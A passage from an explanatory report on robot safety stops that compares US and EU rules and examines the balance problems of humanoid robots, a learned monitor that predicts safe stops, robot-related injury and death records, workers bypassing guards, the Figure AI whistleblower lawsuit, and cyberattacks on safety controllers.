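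If the detector then missed a hand, OSHA could cite the warehouse for inadequate guarding. It could not normally cite a software developer that had no employees or responsibilities at the site, even if the developer knew far more about the network's weaknesses than the warehouse did. The injured worker might be able to sue the developer, but the case could take years and would depend on state law.

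The authorities also have different powers over the product. OSHA can order the Ohio warehouse to correct the hazard, but it cannot recall the same detector from other warehouses. A European market surveillance authority can restrict sales or order a recall, and it shares its findings with other member states. Losing access to the market could cost a company that sells thousands of detectors much more than a fine.

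Each EU member state sets its own fines for breaking the Machinery Regulation, so the same unsafe stop could cost a manufacturer more in one country than in another. The regulation requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and allows criminal penalties for serious infringements.

European manufacturers also face lawsuits. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product. If an injured person shows a robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes the robot was defective. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, but doing so would be difficult if the robot lacked a stop.

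### The case for each approach

The best argument for the European system is that the manufacturer knows most about the robot and can correct its design most cheaply. The operator of a warehouse with 30 employees can check a fence for gaps but cannot work out how often a neural network will fail to detect a gloved hand. If every buyer had to investigate this separately, many would do it badly, and the same defect could injure people at several sites before anyone noticed the pattern.

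However, Europe's rules don't require anyone outside the company to examine the stop in the French parcel cell before sale, so a careless integrator can put a CE marking on a cell with a badly placed light curtain. The law does require an outside assessment for the most novel components, but standards to guide the assessor don't exist yet, so a useful detector may reach the market late.

A requirement for outside approval can block a technology completely. In 1988, OSHA allowed factories to use a light curtain to start a mechanical power press automatically once the operator's hands were clear. This could speed up work and spare operators from pressing buttons for every stroke, but an independent organization recognized by OSHA had to validate each system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organization had taken on that role, so no factory could use the method under the rule.

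The American system avoids that problem for most robots. An employer can adopt a better safeguard without waiting for a legislature or a standards committee. The employer's duty to protect workers continues as a robot ages and its use changes, and it covers robots bought long before the current standard. That duty matters because, in the Alabama case, a well-designed stop would not have made it safe to enter the station without lockout.

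An employer may learn of a violation only after an accident. OSHA has said there are roughly 1,850 federal and state inspectors, or about one for every 70,000 workers, so most robot cells will go for years without an inspection. Large manufacturers may follow R15.06 anyway, because their customers demand it and they sell the same robots in Europe. A small company that installs its own cheap robot arm may have neither reason to follow it.

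US and European rules can lead to nearly identical hardware for a conventional protective stop, and the employer's maintenance may matter more than the law the robot was sold under. Europe's approach has a clearer advantage for a learned detector, because a buyer cannot judge the detector by looking at it. Someone with access to the test data needs to assess it before people rely on it.

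## What if cutting the power is itself dangerous?

Robot arms are fairly easy to stop because most are fail-passive, meaning they are safe without power. The motors lose their torque, springs close the brakes, and the arm stays where it is. But if a stop cuts a walking humanoid's power in mid-stride, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who needed protection. To be safe near people, it has to come to a balanced standstill and hold it, which takes working motors, sensors and software. This is an active safe state, meaning one that the machine must keep working to maintain.

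Some fixed robots have a milder version of this problem. A suction gripper drops its parcel when the vacuum pump loses power, and a robot that stops halfway through a weld may leave a joint that breaks later. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, notes that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and recommends interrupting robots at random points to check that they end each action as planned. Designers can often solve these problems with passive parts, such as a spring that keeps a gripper closed, but a spring can't keep a biped upright.

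Under EU law, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, so a switch that simply cut a walking robot's power would be hard to justify near people.

### Why a walking robot falls

An object at rest stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. That area is large for a table, but for a humanoid robot it is little more than the area of its feet, and it shrinks to a single sole when one foot is in the air. During a brisk walk, the centre of mass is often outside even that area, and the robot stays up only by putting the next foot down in time.

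Without torque, the robot's hips, knees and ankles give way. Brakes on the joints would not solve this, because they would turn the robot into a statue, and a statue with one leg in the air topples. The simplest model of the fall is an upside-down pendulum. If the centre of mass starts at rest at a small horizontal distance x₀ from the point of support, that distance grows as

x(t) = x₀ × cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g)

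Here h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1 metre, τ is 0.32 seconds. An offset of 1 cm grows to about 11 cm after 1 second and roughly half a metre after 1.5 seconds.

In the same model, a walking robot must put a foot on the capture point to stop. This point is v × τ ahead of its centre of mass, where v is the robot's speed. At 1 metre per second, that is 32 cm ahead, so the robot needs power for at least one more step.

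A fall can do serious harm. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists the company's humanoid as 1.9 metres tall and 90 kg. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7.5 metres per second, 30 times the reduced-speed limit for industrial robots. A robot whose knees folded would hit the floor more slowly, but its landing spot would be harder to predict.

### The Siemens humanoid cell

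Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. The standards for machine controls treat the state without power as the safe one, which it is not for a biped. The team at Siemens built its cell around the Unitree G1 partly to find exactly where in the chain the gap lies.

Established methods can rate everything up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller, but not the robot's response to it. That response depends on an ordinary onboard computer and the manufacturer's proprietary balancing software, rather than on contactors with a known failure rate.

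The team put a software version of an industrial controller on the robot's own computer, next to the balancing software. The stop message therefore arrives at a standard interface that safety engineers know how to examine. But the robot's computer is not safety-rated, so the interface makes this weakness easier to locate but does not remove it.

| Stage of the stop | Shortest time | Longest time | Can established methods rate it? |
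|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | 11 ms | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 ms | 10 ms | Yes |
| Safety program runs | 15 ms | 40 ms | Yes |
| Radio carries the stop message | 30 ms | 39 ms | Yes |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5 ms | 20 ms | No |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 ms | 1,000 ms | No |
| Total | 365 ms | 1,120 ms | |

The certified stages take at most a tenth of a second. The robot's own response, which nobody can yet certify, can take ten times as long and so account for nearly all of the total response time.

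Ding and colleagues give the worst case as about 1.1 seconds, which matches the table, but this total uses the radio's usual delay. A true worst case has to include the watchdog timer's full 192 milliseconds, which brings it to about 1.27 seconds.

The slowest of the twelve connection-failure trials took 1.3 seconds, close to this figure. The G1 never fell in those trials, but with so few of them, the chance of falling could still be as high as 22% per stop, at 95% confidence. The test plan also covers people entering while the robot walks, picks up a cube or puts one down, ideally with 20 to 30 trials each. The team has left full measurements of stopping distance to a follow-up study.

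The stopping time varies so much partly because it depends on where the robot is in its stride. A robot with both feet on the floor can slow down quickly, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. Braking harder does not always help, because a sudden halt can push the robot too far off balance to recover. A faster stop is usually safer for a robot arm, but a humanoid needs the fastest stop that does not make it fall.

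It is also unclear which stop category this is. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, a controlled stop after which the power goes off. But a standing robot needs power to keep its balance, so the stop looks more like category 2, in which the power stays on. The standards do not allow category 2 for an emergency stop. To complete a category 1 stop, the robot would have to sit or lie down before the power went off.

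A humanoid robot can still be dangerous after it stops moving. An arm with its brakes on stays safe if its software crashes or its battery dies, but a standing humanoid has to keep balancing for as long as someone is nearby. If a sensor fails or the robot is shoved hard, it could fall on a technician who has just walked up to it. For now, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting how often stops occur, keeping the robot to walking speeds it can recover from, and physically protecting people against falls.

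### How far away a person has to be

A slow stop needs a lot of space. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds. With the same kind of light curtain as the parcel cell, the safety-distance formula gives a minimum of 1.89 metres, compared with 0.61 metres there.

The Siemens cell measures 3 by 1.5 metres and is open on one side. If the opening is on a long side, a light curtain across it would be too close wherever the robot stood, because the cell is only 1.5 metres deep. If the opening is on a short side, the robot would have to stay in the 1.1 metres farthest from the curtain. Otherwise, the curtain has to stand some distance outside the cell. Allowing for the full watchdog time adds another 25 cm to the required distance.

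These distances assume the robot is not walking towards the person. At half a metre per second, it could move up to 55 cm closer in 1.1 seconds. Ding and colleagues limit this movement by restricting the robot's speed and the points it walks between. They treat the resulting distance as a worst-case estimate rather than a certified value, because it depends on a stopping time they measured but cannot guarantee.

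The formula also assumes that the danger ends when the machine stops. If a humanoid stopped correctly and then fell over, part of it could land up to its own height closer to the person. Allowing for such a fall by a robot the size of Atlas would double the 1.89 metres.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a stop works from some positions and fails from others, it would help to know in advance which are which. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this for a G1. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, gave the robot a fallback controller that brings it to an upright stance with both feet on the floor and its arms in a set position. For any state x of the robot, meaning its posture, position and movement, they define

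V(x) = the probability that a stop starting in x reaches this stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit

A state is safely stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. The definition depends on the fallback controller, so the same posture could be safely stoppable with one controller but not another.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and finding it by experiment would mean letting an expensive robot fall over many times, so the team used simulation. They recorded the G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. They placed a simulated robot in the recorded states, triggered the fallback controller, and labelled each state safe or unsafe according to what happened. They trained the network to predict the label from the state.

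Most moments in a task are easy to classify, so training on them improves the network little. After each round of training, the team therefore looked for the kinds of state where the network made its worst errors and sampled those more densely in the next round. After 17 rounds and 7,339 labelled states, the network detected 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on about as many evenly sampled states. It took 12,564 evenly sampled states to reach 89.2%.

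Even when the team sampled states evenly, about 28% were unsafe to stop in. Most of these unsafe stops did not end in a fall. Typically, the robot's legs were already still and its upper body hit something as it moved into the resting stance, because the fallback controller did not account for the surroundings. A better fallback controller could probably prevent many of these collisions. Because most of the unsafe stops were not falls, the experiment provides less evidence about falls in mid-stride than its purpose would suggest.

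The threshold determines how cautious the monitor is. A cautious setting misses few unsafe states but also rejects many safe ones.

| Test | Unsafe states caught | Safe states passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99.4% | 62% |
| Simulation, middle setting | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, least cautious setting | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Real robot, five new runs | 94.1% | 70.0% |

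The last test used states from a real G1, but the team still labeled them by simulating the stops. The result therefore shows that the monitor works on a real robot's movements, but not how often the real robot would have fallen. Targeted sampling also helped less than it had in simulation. A network trained on evenly sampled states from the same number of runs caught 93.3% of unsafe states and passed 77.3% of safe ones, although it needed two-thirds more data.

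The monitor's accuracy also depends on the floor. When the team raised the friction in simulation, the share of unsafe states it caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. On a floor with more grip, the robot's feet stick as it brakes instead of sliding a little, and the robot tips over them. A factory could make the monitor less reliable just by laying rubber mats.

The monitor would trigger the fallback controller before the robot reached a state from which it could no longer stop safely. This resembles the checker in a Simplex architecture, which keeps a machine within recoverable states, except that a neural network estimates the boundary of those states, whereas engineers can prove it in the classic design. The monitor also does not help much if a person steps through the light curtain while the robot is unable to stop safely, because continuing to move may be as dangerous as stopping.

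### Does 99% accuracy amount to SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the requirements of Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2. The 99% probably comes from the IEC 61508 scale for safety functions needed no more than once a year. On that scale, SIL 2 permits up to one failure per hundred uses. For functions in frequent or continuous use, which is the normal case on machines, SIL 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

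Suppose a humanoid heads into a dangerous state once an hour, and only the monitor can prevent an accident. At its most cautious setting, the monitor missed 0.62% of such states. At that rate, it would fail dangerously 6.2 × 10⁻³ times per hour, about 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit. To stay within the limit, the robot could head into a dangerous state only once every 6,200 hours, or about eight and a half months of continuous work. In the experiment, the G1 headed into dangerous states during ordinary picking and placing.

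The claim has other problems. The 99.4% is a share of individual states, many of which came from the same movement a moment apart, so they are not independent tests. A SIL also covers hardware failures and how engineers developed the software. At the setting that reaches 99.4%, the monitor would flag as unsafe 38% of the moments when stopping was safe, which would leave the robot little time to work.

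Ding and colleagues, writing five months later, are more cautious, even though three of them also worked on the monitor. They say the monitor can reduce the remaining risk, but that a prediction learned from data does not by itself support a certifiable failure rate or diagnostic coverage. Their view fits the results better. Even without a SIL, the monitor could help engineers find and fix the states in which a stop fails.

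### A standard for robots that balance

Existing safety standards do not fully cover humanoid robots. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include bipeds, four-legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots. ISO is drafting a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that don't need power to stay upright.

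The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover a humanoid that cleans homes or serves customers. It also covers only the robot itself, and a planned second part will cover installing robots for particular applications.

The catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISS, still listed the document as a working draft, *ISO/WD 25785-1*, in June 2025. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. National standards bodies normally vote on a later draft before publication. In March 2026, DIN began a project to adopt the standard as DIN EN ISO 25785-1. A European edition could eventually give manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

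Robot makers are closely involved in work on the standard. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) names three leaders of the US delegation, who come from the humanoid makers Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics and the trade group A3. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility also proposed the standard. The two companies know best how their robots fail, since few others have run humanoids in factories, but they also have a commercial interest in requirements that their designs can meet.

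Academic research offers limited help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer address standards.

### What two makers do when a person comes near

Agility Robotics learned about the fail-passive gap from its own humanoid robot, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with the controller failed. Stopping when the signal disappears is good practice for a robot arm, but it created a new hazard for Digit.

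Agility next put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop. Pressing the emergency button leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility announced these features in March 2025, along with emergency buttons on the robot and on a wireless pendant. Automation World reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d. That rating does not show that Digit will keep its balance during the stop, and Agility still kept its robots behind barriers.

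At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said that no humanoids were "cooperatively safe". Wise used the term for robots that can share a space with people without touching the same objects, according to Tech Briefs.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to change that. It uses sensors and AI software to detect people, and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, it drops into a low squat when a person comes around a corner. The response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected," according to Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*).

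The squat makes sense for a machine that can fall, but it depends on the robot first detecting the person. Because that detection uses AI, Agility has the same difficulty showing a low failure rate as any other maker of a learned protective stop. A supervisor can also stop the robot with a handheld pendant from the safety company FORT Robotics. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), so customers have not yet tested the design.

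Boston Dynamics describes a simpler response for Atlas, which pauses when a person comes within a certain radius and waits until they have passed. Padding and a design with few places to trap a finger reduce the harm from contact. Pausing protects a passer-by from a swinging arm, but if Atlas stays standing, the 90 kg robot still has to balance while the person walks past. Digit's squat reduces the risk from a fall further, but interrupts its work for longer each time someone comes by.

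### Comparing the remedies

The most useful question to ask of any remedy is whether people are still safe if the balancing software fails.

| Remedy | Are people safe if the balancing software fails? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rated onboard computer | No | Expensive hardware and assessment |
| Crouching or sitting | Only once the robot is down | Time, and an interrupted task |
| Static stability | Yes, because the robot does not need such software | A wider base and trouble with steps |
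| Fenced cell | Yes, as long as they stay outside | Floor space, and no work side by side |

A safety-rated onboard computer would close part of the gap that Ding and colleagues found. The chip company NVIDIA sells a robot computer, IGX Thor, with a "safety island", a separate section with its own power supply, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes this section as capable of SIL 3, which means that a system built around it could reach that level, though a robot containing it does not necessarily do so. Agility uses IGX Thor in its system for detecting people.

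Such a computer, with its known hardware failure rate, could receive a stop message and check the robot's response. But if the balancing software put a foot in the wrong place, the robot would still fall, however reliable the processor was. NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab that examines how customers have built its products into their robots, and Agility is using it to prepare Digit for certification. An outside certifier still has to make the final assessment, which matters because NVIDIA benefits when robots that use its chips succeed.

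Crouching reduces both the chance of a fall and the harm it can do. Halving the height of a robot's centre of mass halves the energy that a fall can release. Once the robot is sitting on a broad enough base, it is fail-passive and the power can go off. But it still has to balance on the way down, and sitting down takes time. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot would have to start early. A robot carrying a heavy part might also have to put it down first.

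A robot with a statically stable base, such as a platform with four wheels, stays upright without power, so a stop can cut the power and apply the brakes, as on a robot arm. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls legged humanoids less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar machines on wheels.

Even a wheeled robot can tip if it brakes too hard. On a level floor, this happens when its deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where b is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front edge of its base and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b at 25 cm and h at 80 cm, the limit is about 3.1 metres per second squared. If lifting a load raises the centre of mass to 1 metre, the limit falls to about 2.5. The designer therefore has to set the braking force for the highest and heaviest load,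 but calculating and testing that limit is much easier than validating software that balances a biped. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over a cable, but an employer should have a good reason for choosing legs for a job on a flat factory floor.

A fenced cell is the most dependable protection against a falling biped today, because a strong enough fence keeps everyone outside it safe even if every other safeguard fails. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those dimensions are in feet, the cells would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres. Diez was promoting a robot designed to work without walls. His objection is still fair for large fleets, but weaker for a factory with three humanoids.

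People still have to enter a fenced cell to clear jams or make repairs. A gate with guard locking can make this safer if it stays locked until the robot has sat down and its motors have lost power, rather than unlocking as soon as the robot stands still. If the robot fell while sitting down, nobody would be in the cell.

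## Do stops work in practice?

Hardware stops very likely prevent injuries, but nobody has good figures on how many, because accident records leave out the people whom a stop protected. The records are more informative about when deaths happen. In the United States, more than half of the robot-related deaths researchers have confirmed happened during maintenance, when a worker may already be past the light curtain and out of reach of the stop button.

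### Two counts of robot deaths

Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government agency, have published two counts of robot-related deaths at work. In 2017, the agency announced that it had identified 61 between 1992 and 2015. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found only 41, although it covers two more years.

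The figure of 61 came from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center*. Layne used the same census, so the data source does not explain the gap. The two counts most likely used different definitions of a robot death. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read every match. Layne excluded cases where a robot was part of the worker's job but played no part in the death. The earlier count may have used a wider search or a looser test, but Layne does not discuss it.

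The count of 41 has the better documented method, but it is probably too low. Some descriptions may not mention that the machine was a robot, and Layne's search did not include terms such as "manipulator". Investigators in Washington State also rely on keywords to find robot injuries. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* notes that a standard classification would help.

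Layne found seven to nine deaths in each five- or six-year period. Meanwhile, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories shared in that growth, the risk per robot fell. Better stops may have contributed, but so may stronger fences, better training, or production lines that need fewer people nearby. The numbers are also too small to show a moderate trend, since chance alone could move a count of eight by about three either way.

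### Why a stop button rarely helps during maintenance

The accident descriptions give some idea of what people were doing when they died. The groups in this table overlap.

| Detail in the accident description | Deaths out of 41 |
|---|---|
| The robot touched the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Someone was maintaining the robot | 24 |
| The maintenance was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting | 12 |
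| A robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 |
| The robot was mobile | 7 |

The figure for maintenance is a minimum because many early descriptions were brief. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after. Layne suggests that better records may explain some of this rise. The number of people who died inside a safeguarded space is unknown. Ten descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, but that does not establish where the person was standing, and the other 31 may leave out safeguards that were present.

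A stop button outside a cell is of little use to someone clearing a jam inside it. A colleague could press it, but would first have to notice the danger. In many of these accidents, the robot also seemed to be at rest until it restarted, so nobody had a reason to press the button. Lockout protects against such a restart.

A protective stop helps more, but the type of sensor matters. A light curtain monitors only the opening. Once a technician is inside, standing beside the arm, the beams are clear again, and a colleague who cannot see the technician could reset the stop and restart the robot. A laser scanner that covers the floor inside the cell would keep blocking the restart, unless the technician had climbed onto the equipment.

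Layne summarizes several deaths that government investigators examined in detail. In the first, in 1984, a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting down the power, and the robot's arm struck the worker. In another, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, which set a robotic platform moving. A third worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when an injection-moulding machine began its next cycle. A fourth was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated.

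In all four cases, the robot still had power and nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out. The movements appear to have been ordinary cycles and restarts. An overspeed monitor would not have triggered, because a robot can kill someone at normal speed.

### The death of Robert Williams

The first person known to have been killed by a robot in the United States was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. On January 25, 1979, he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts that an automatic system normally retrieved, and one of the system's arms struck and killed him. The robot kept working, and according to Layne, 30 minutes passed before anyone found his body.

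Williams's family sued the manufacturer, Litton Industries, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million. Their lawyers argued that the system lacked safety devices, such as an alarm to warn people that an arm was approaching. An interlocked gate would have addressed the danger more directly by stopping the arms when somebody entered the rack. The system kept running for half an hour, which shows that it also had no effective way to detect a person in its path or stop after a collision.

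### Injuries that people survive

Deaths are rare, so injury records are also useful. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyses the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022 and identifies 77 robot accidents, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while the mobile robots mainly broke legs.

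These injuries suggest where safeguards fall short. The paper recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands, arms and legs.

The figure of 77 leaves out Michigan, California and about 20 other states, because OSHA's database covers only states where the federal agency inspects private workplaces. Michigan tied with Ohio for the most robot-related deaths in Layne's study, with six each. The database also covers only injuries that led to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye.

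Insurance claims include milder injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, contact with objects and equipment accounts for 57.9% of claims, and overexertion and similar strains for 20.6%. A protective stop cannot prevent a back injury from lifting parts into a robot cell. The claims cost more than $8.3 million, and 91% of that came from injuries that kept people off work.

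About three-quarters of the Ohio claims involved robot arms in spaces shared with people. The claims do not include how many hours people spent near each kind of arm, so they cannot show that arms in shared spaces are more dangerous than fenced ones. Arms designed for shared spaces were rare in the early 2000s, so some of these claims may have involved people working close to ordinary robots.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 355 (96%) were in manufacturing, which had 89% of the country's industrial robots. The difference is small, and heavier machines or more frequent contact could explain it as easily as worse safeguards.

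The European evidence is older but fits the American pattern. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese research in which many robot injuries happened during maintenance, repair, testing, setup and programming. Those robots had far fewer safety functions than current ones, but people still have to enter cells for the same jobs.

### People who defeat safeguards

A stop can also fail to protect people because somebody has switched it off. In 2006, Germany's statutory accident insurers published an estimate, based on a survey, that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. They attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to bypassing. The figure of 37% is only a rough guide to robot cells, because the survey was not specifically about robots and people may hide bypassing that breaks the rules.

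People usually bypass a stop to get their work done. A technician may need to watch the moving gripper up close to find out why it drops parcels, which is impossible if opening the gate stops the arm. Others want to save time. If the parcel cell stops ten times a shift and each restart takes two minutes, it loses 20 minutes of production, or about 4% of the shift. Someone with a production target can recover most of that time by taping a spare magnet to the gate switch.

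Bypassing a protective stop can matter more than hardware reliability. A stop at the lower limit of PL d, tested yearly, is out of action about 0.44% of the time. If a technician disables the light curtain for one eight-hour shift a month in a cell that runs day and night, that adds another 1.1%. People are also more likely to reach in during that shift, since that is usually why they disabled the curtain. A more reliable safety controller would not solve this problem.

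Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocked guards, designers should therefore look for reasons someone might defeat a guard. They go through the machine's tasks and check whether bypassing the guard would make each one faster, more convenient or easier to see. If so, the best remedy is often to change the machine. For example, a manual mode with reduced speed and an enabling switch would let the technician watch the gripper without bypassing the guard. Coded switches, which respond only to their own matching part, make a bypass harder but don't remove the reason for it.

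Needless stops also tempt staff to disable safeguards. A learned system that adds stops could make a robot cell less safe if its false alarms led staff to disable the light curtain along with it. The designer can reduce this risk by giving the learned system its own switch, so that turning it off leaves the protective stop working.

### How quickly a person can press the button

Research on drivers gives a rough idea of how long a person takes to trigger an emergency stop. In a 2000 review, Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect the signal, and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. In 1.5 seconds, a robot arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres. At the reduced speed of 250 mm per second, it travels about 38 cm. A light curtain like the one in the Siemens cell would react after the faster arm had moved only about 2 cm.

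Factory workers may well be slower to react than drivers, who are watching the road and have a foot near the brake. A worker has to notice that the arm is behaving wrongly, decide that it is an emergency, and find the button, which may be several steps away. Someone already trapped may not be able to reach it. An enabling switch avoids some of the delay because the technician's hand is already on it.

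An emergency stop is still a useful backup when the danger lasts longer than a second or two. A colleague can use it if an arm is pressing someone against a frame, or if a robot keeps dropping heavy parts.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, says the emergency stop at a company workplace was in doubt. He sued Figure on November 21, 2025, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

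The complaint alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. It also alleges that a robot in an impact test produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that Gruendel then pushed for an emergency stop button to protect employees near the robots. According to the complaint, the company cooperated at first but later largely abandoned the work. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that Gruendel had recommended maintaining a certified emergency-stop system.

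Figure dismissed Gruendel on September 2, 2025. The company told CNBC that the reason was poor performance and called the claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Figure had not yet filed a response with the court when *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a post by the blogger Mike Kalil, described the case. These accounts date from early in the case and report no ruling on the allegations.

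A judgment might not settle whether the robots had an adequate stop, because the case is about why Figure dismissed Gruendel. Gruendel could win without proving that the stop was inadequate, since one of the California laws in the complaint protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Figure could win by showing that it had other reasons for the dismissal, whether or not the stop was adequate.

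Even a certified emergency stop would probably not have prevented the alleged punch. If the robot's fist moved at 5 metres per second, it would cover half a metre in a tenth of a second, before anyone could press a button. The button would mainly help to prevent a second punch. A barrier or a safety-rated limit on the arm's speed and force would protect a bystander better.

### Attacks on safety controllers

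Because modern safety controllers run software, an intruder can attack them. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were meant to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous. The attack caused some of them to enter a safe state and stop the plant, which led engineers to discover the intrusion. Robot cells also use this general kind of programmable controller.

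For a robot arm, a hidden change to the safety settings is usually more serious than a false stop command. If an intruder lengthened the delay before a stop by half a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would get 80 cm closer to the arm before it stopped, and the light curtain would still appear to work. A false stop interrupts production, and could also endanger people near a robot that has to balance.

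The checksums in a safety protocol offer limited protection against deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows the method can calculate a valid checksum for a false message. Companies therefore need separate security measures against the cyberattacks that the 2025 robot standard tells them to consider. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, covers measures such as verifying users' identities, restricting what each user can change, and dividing a network into zones with controlled connections between them.

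From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require safety-related control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Manufacturers will also have to protect critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption.

Separating the safety controller from the learned controller also helps security. The learned controller's computer may need an outside connection to update its neural network. If that computer can also change the safety controller's settings, anyone who breaks into it may be able to disable the stop. In a safer design, the safety controller sends its status to that computer but accepts no changes from it. A key switch on the safety controller can block reprogramming during normal operation, as long as someone turns it back after maintenance.

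### What accident records leave out

Counting stops would not show how many injuries they prevent. If the parcel cell runs all year and the technician reaches in 1.25 times an hour, the light curtain triggers about 11,000 stops. In most of them, the arm might have missed the technician's hand anyway. The safety controller's log would look the same whether one stop in 1,000 prevented an injury (11 injuries a year) or only one in 100,000 did (about one injury every nine years).

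A better study would compare injury rates in similar cells before and after a company installed a safeguard, and would record the hours people spent near the robots. It would also need to include near misses. The alleged punch at Figure injured nobody, so it would not appear in the injury statistics above, and Gruendel alleges in the complaint that the company had no formal system for recording such events.

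The existing figures are an especially weak guide to learned controllers. Most of the deaths in Layne's study, which ends in 2017, appear to have involved traditional industrial robots. A robot with a learned controller may move unexpectedly more often than a traditional one during normal production. An automatic stop can do more good in that situation than when someone is working inside a cell without lockout.

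Companies could collect some of the missing evidence from these robots by recording the target positions that the learned controller outputs just after a stop, along with the location of the technician's hand. They could then use a simulation to estimate whether the arm would have hit the hand. The estimate would be imperfect, because the controller might have changed the arm's path as the hand came closer, but it would help to distinguish stops that prevented an injury from those that only delayed work.
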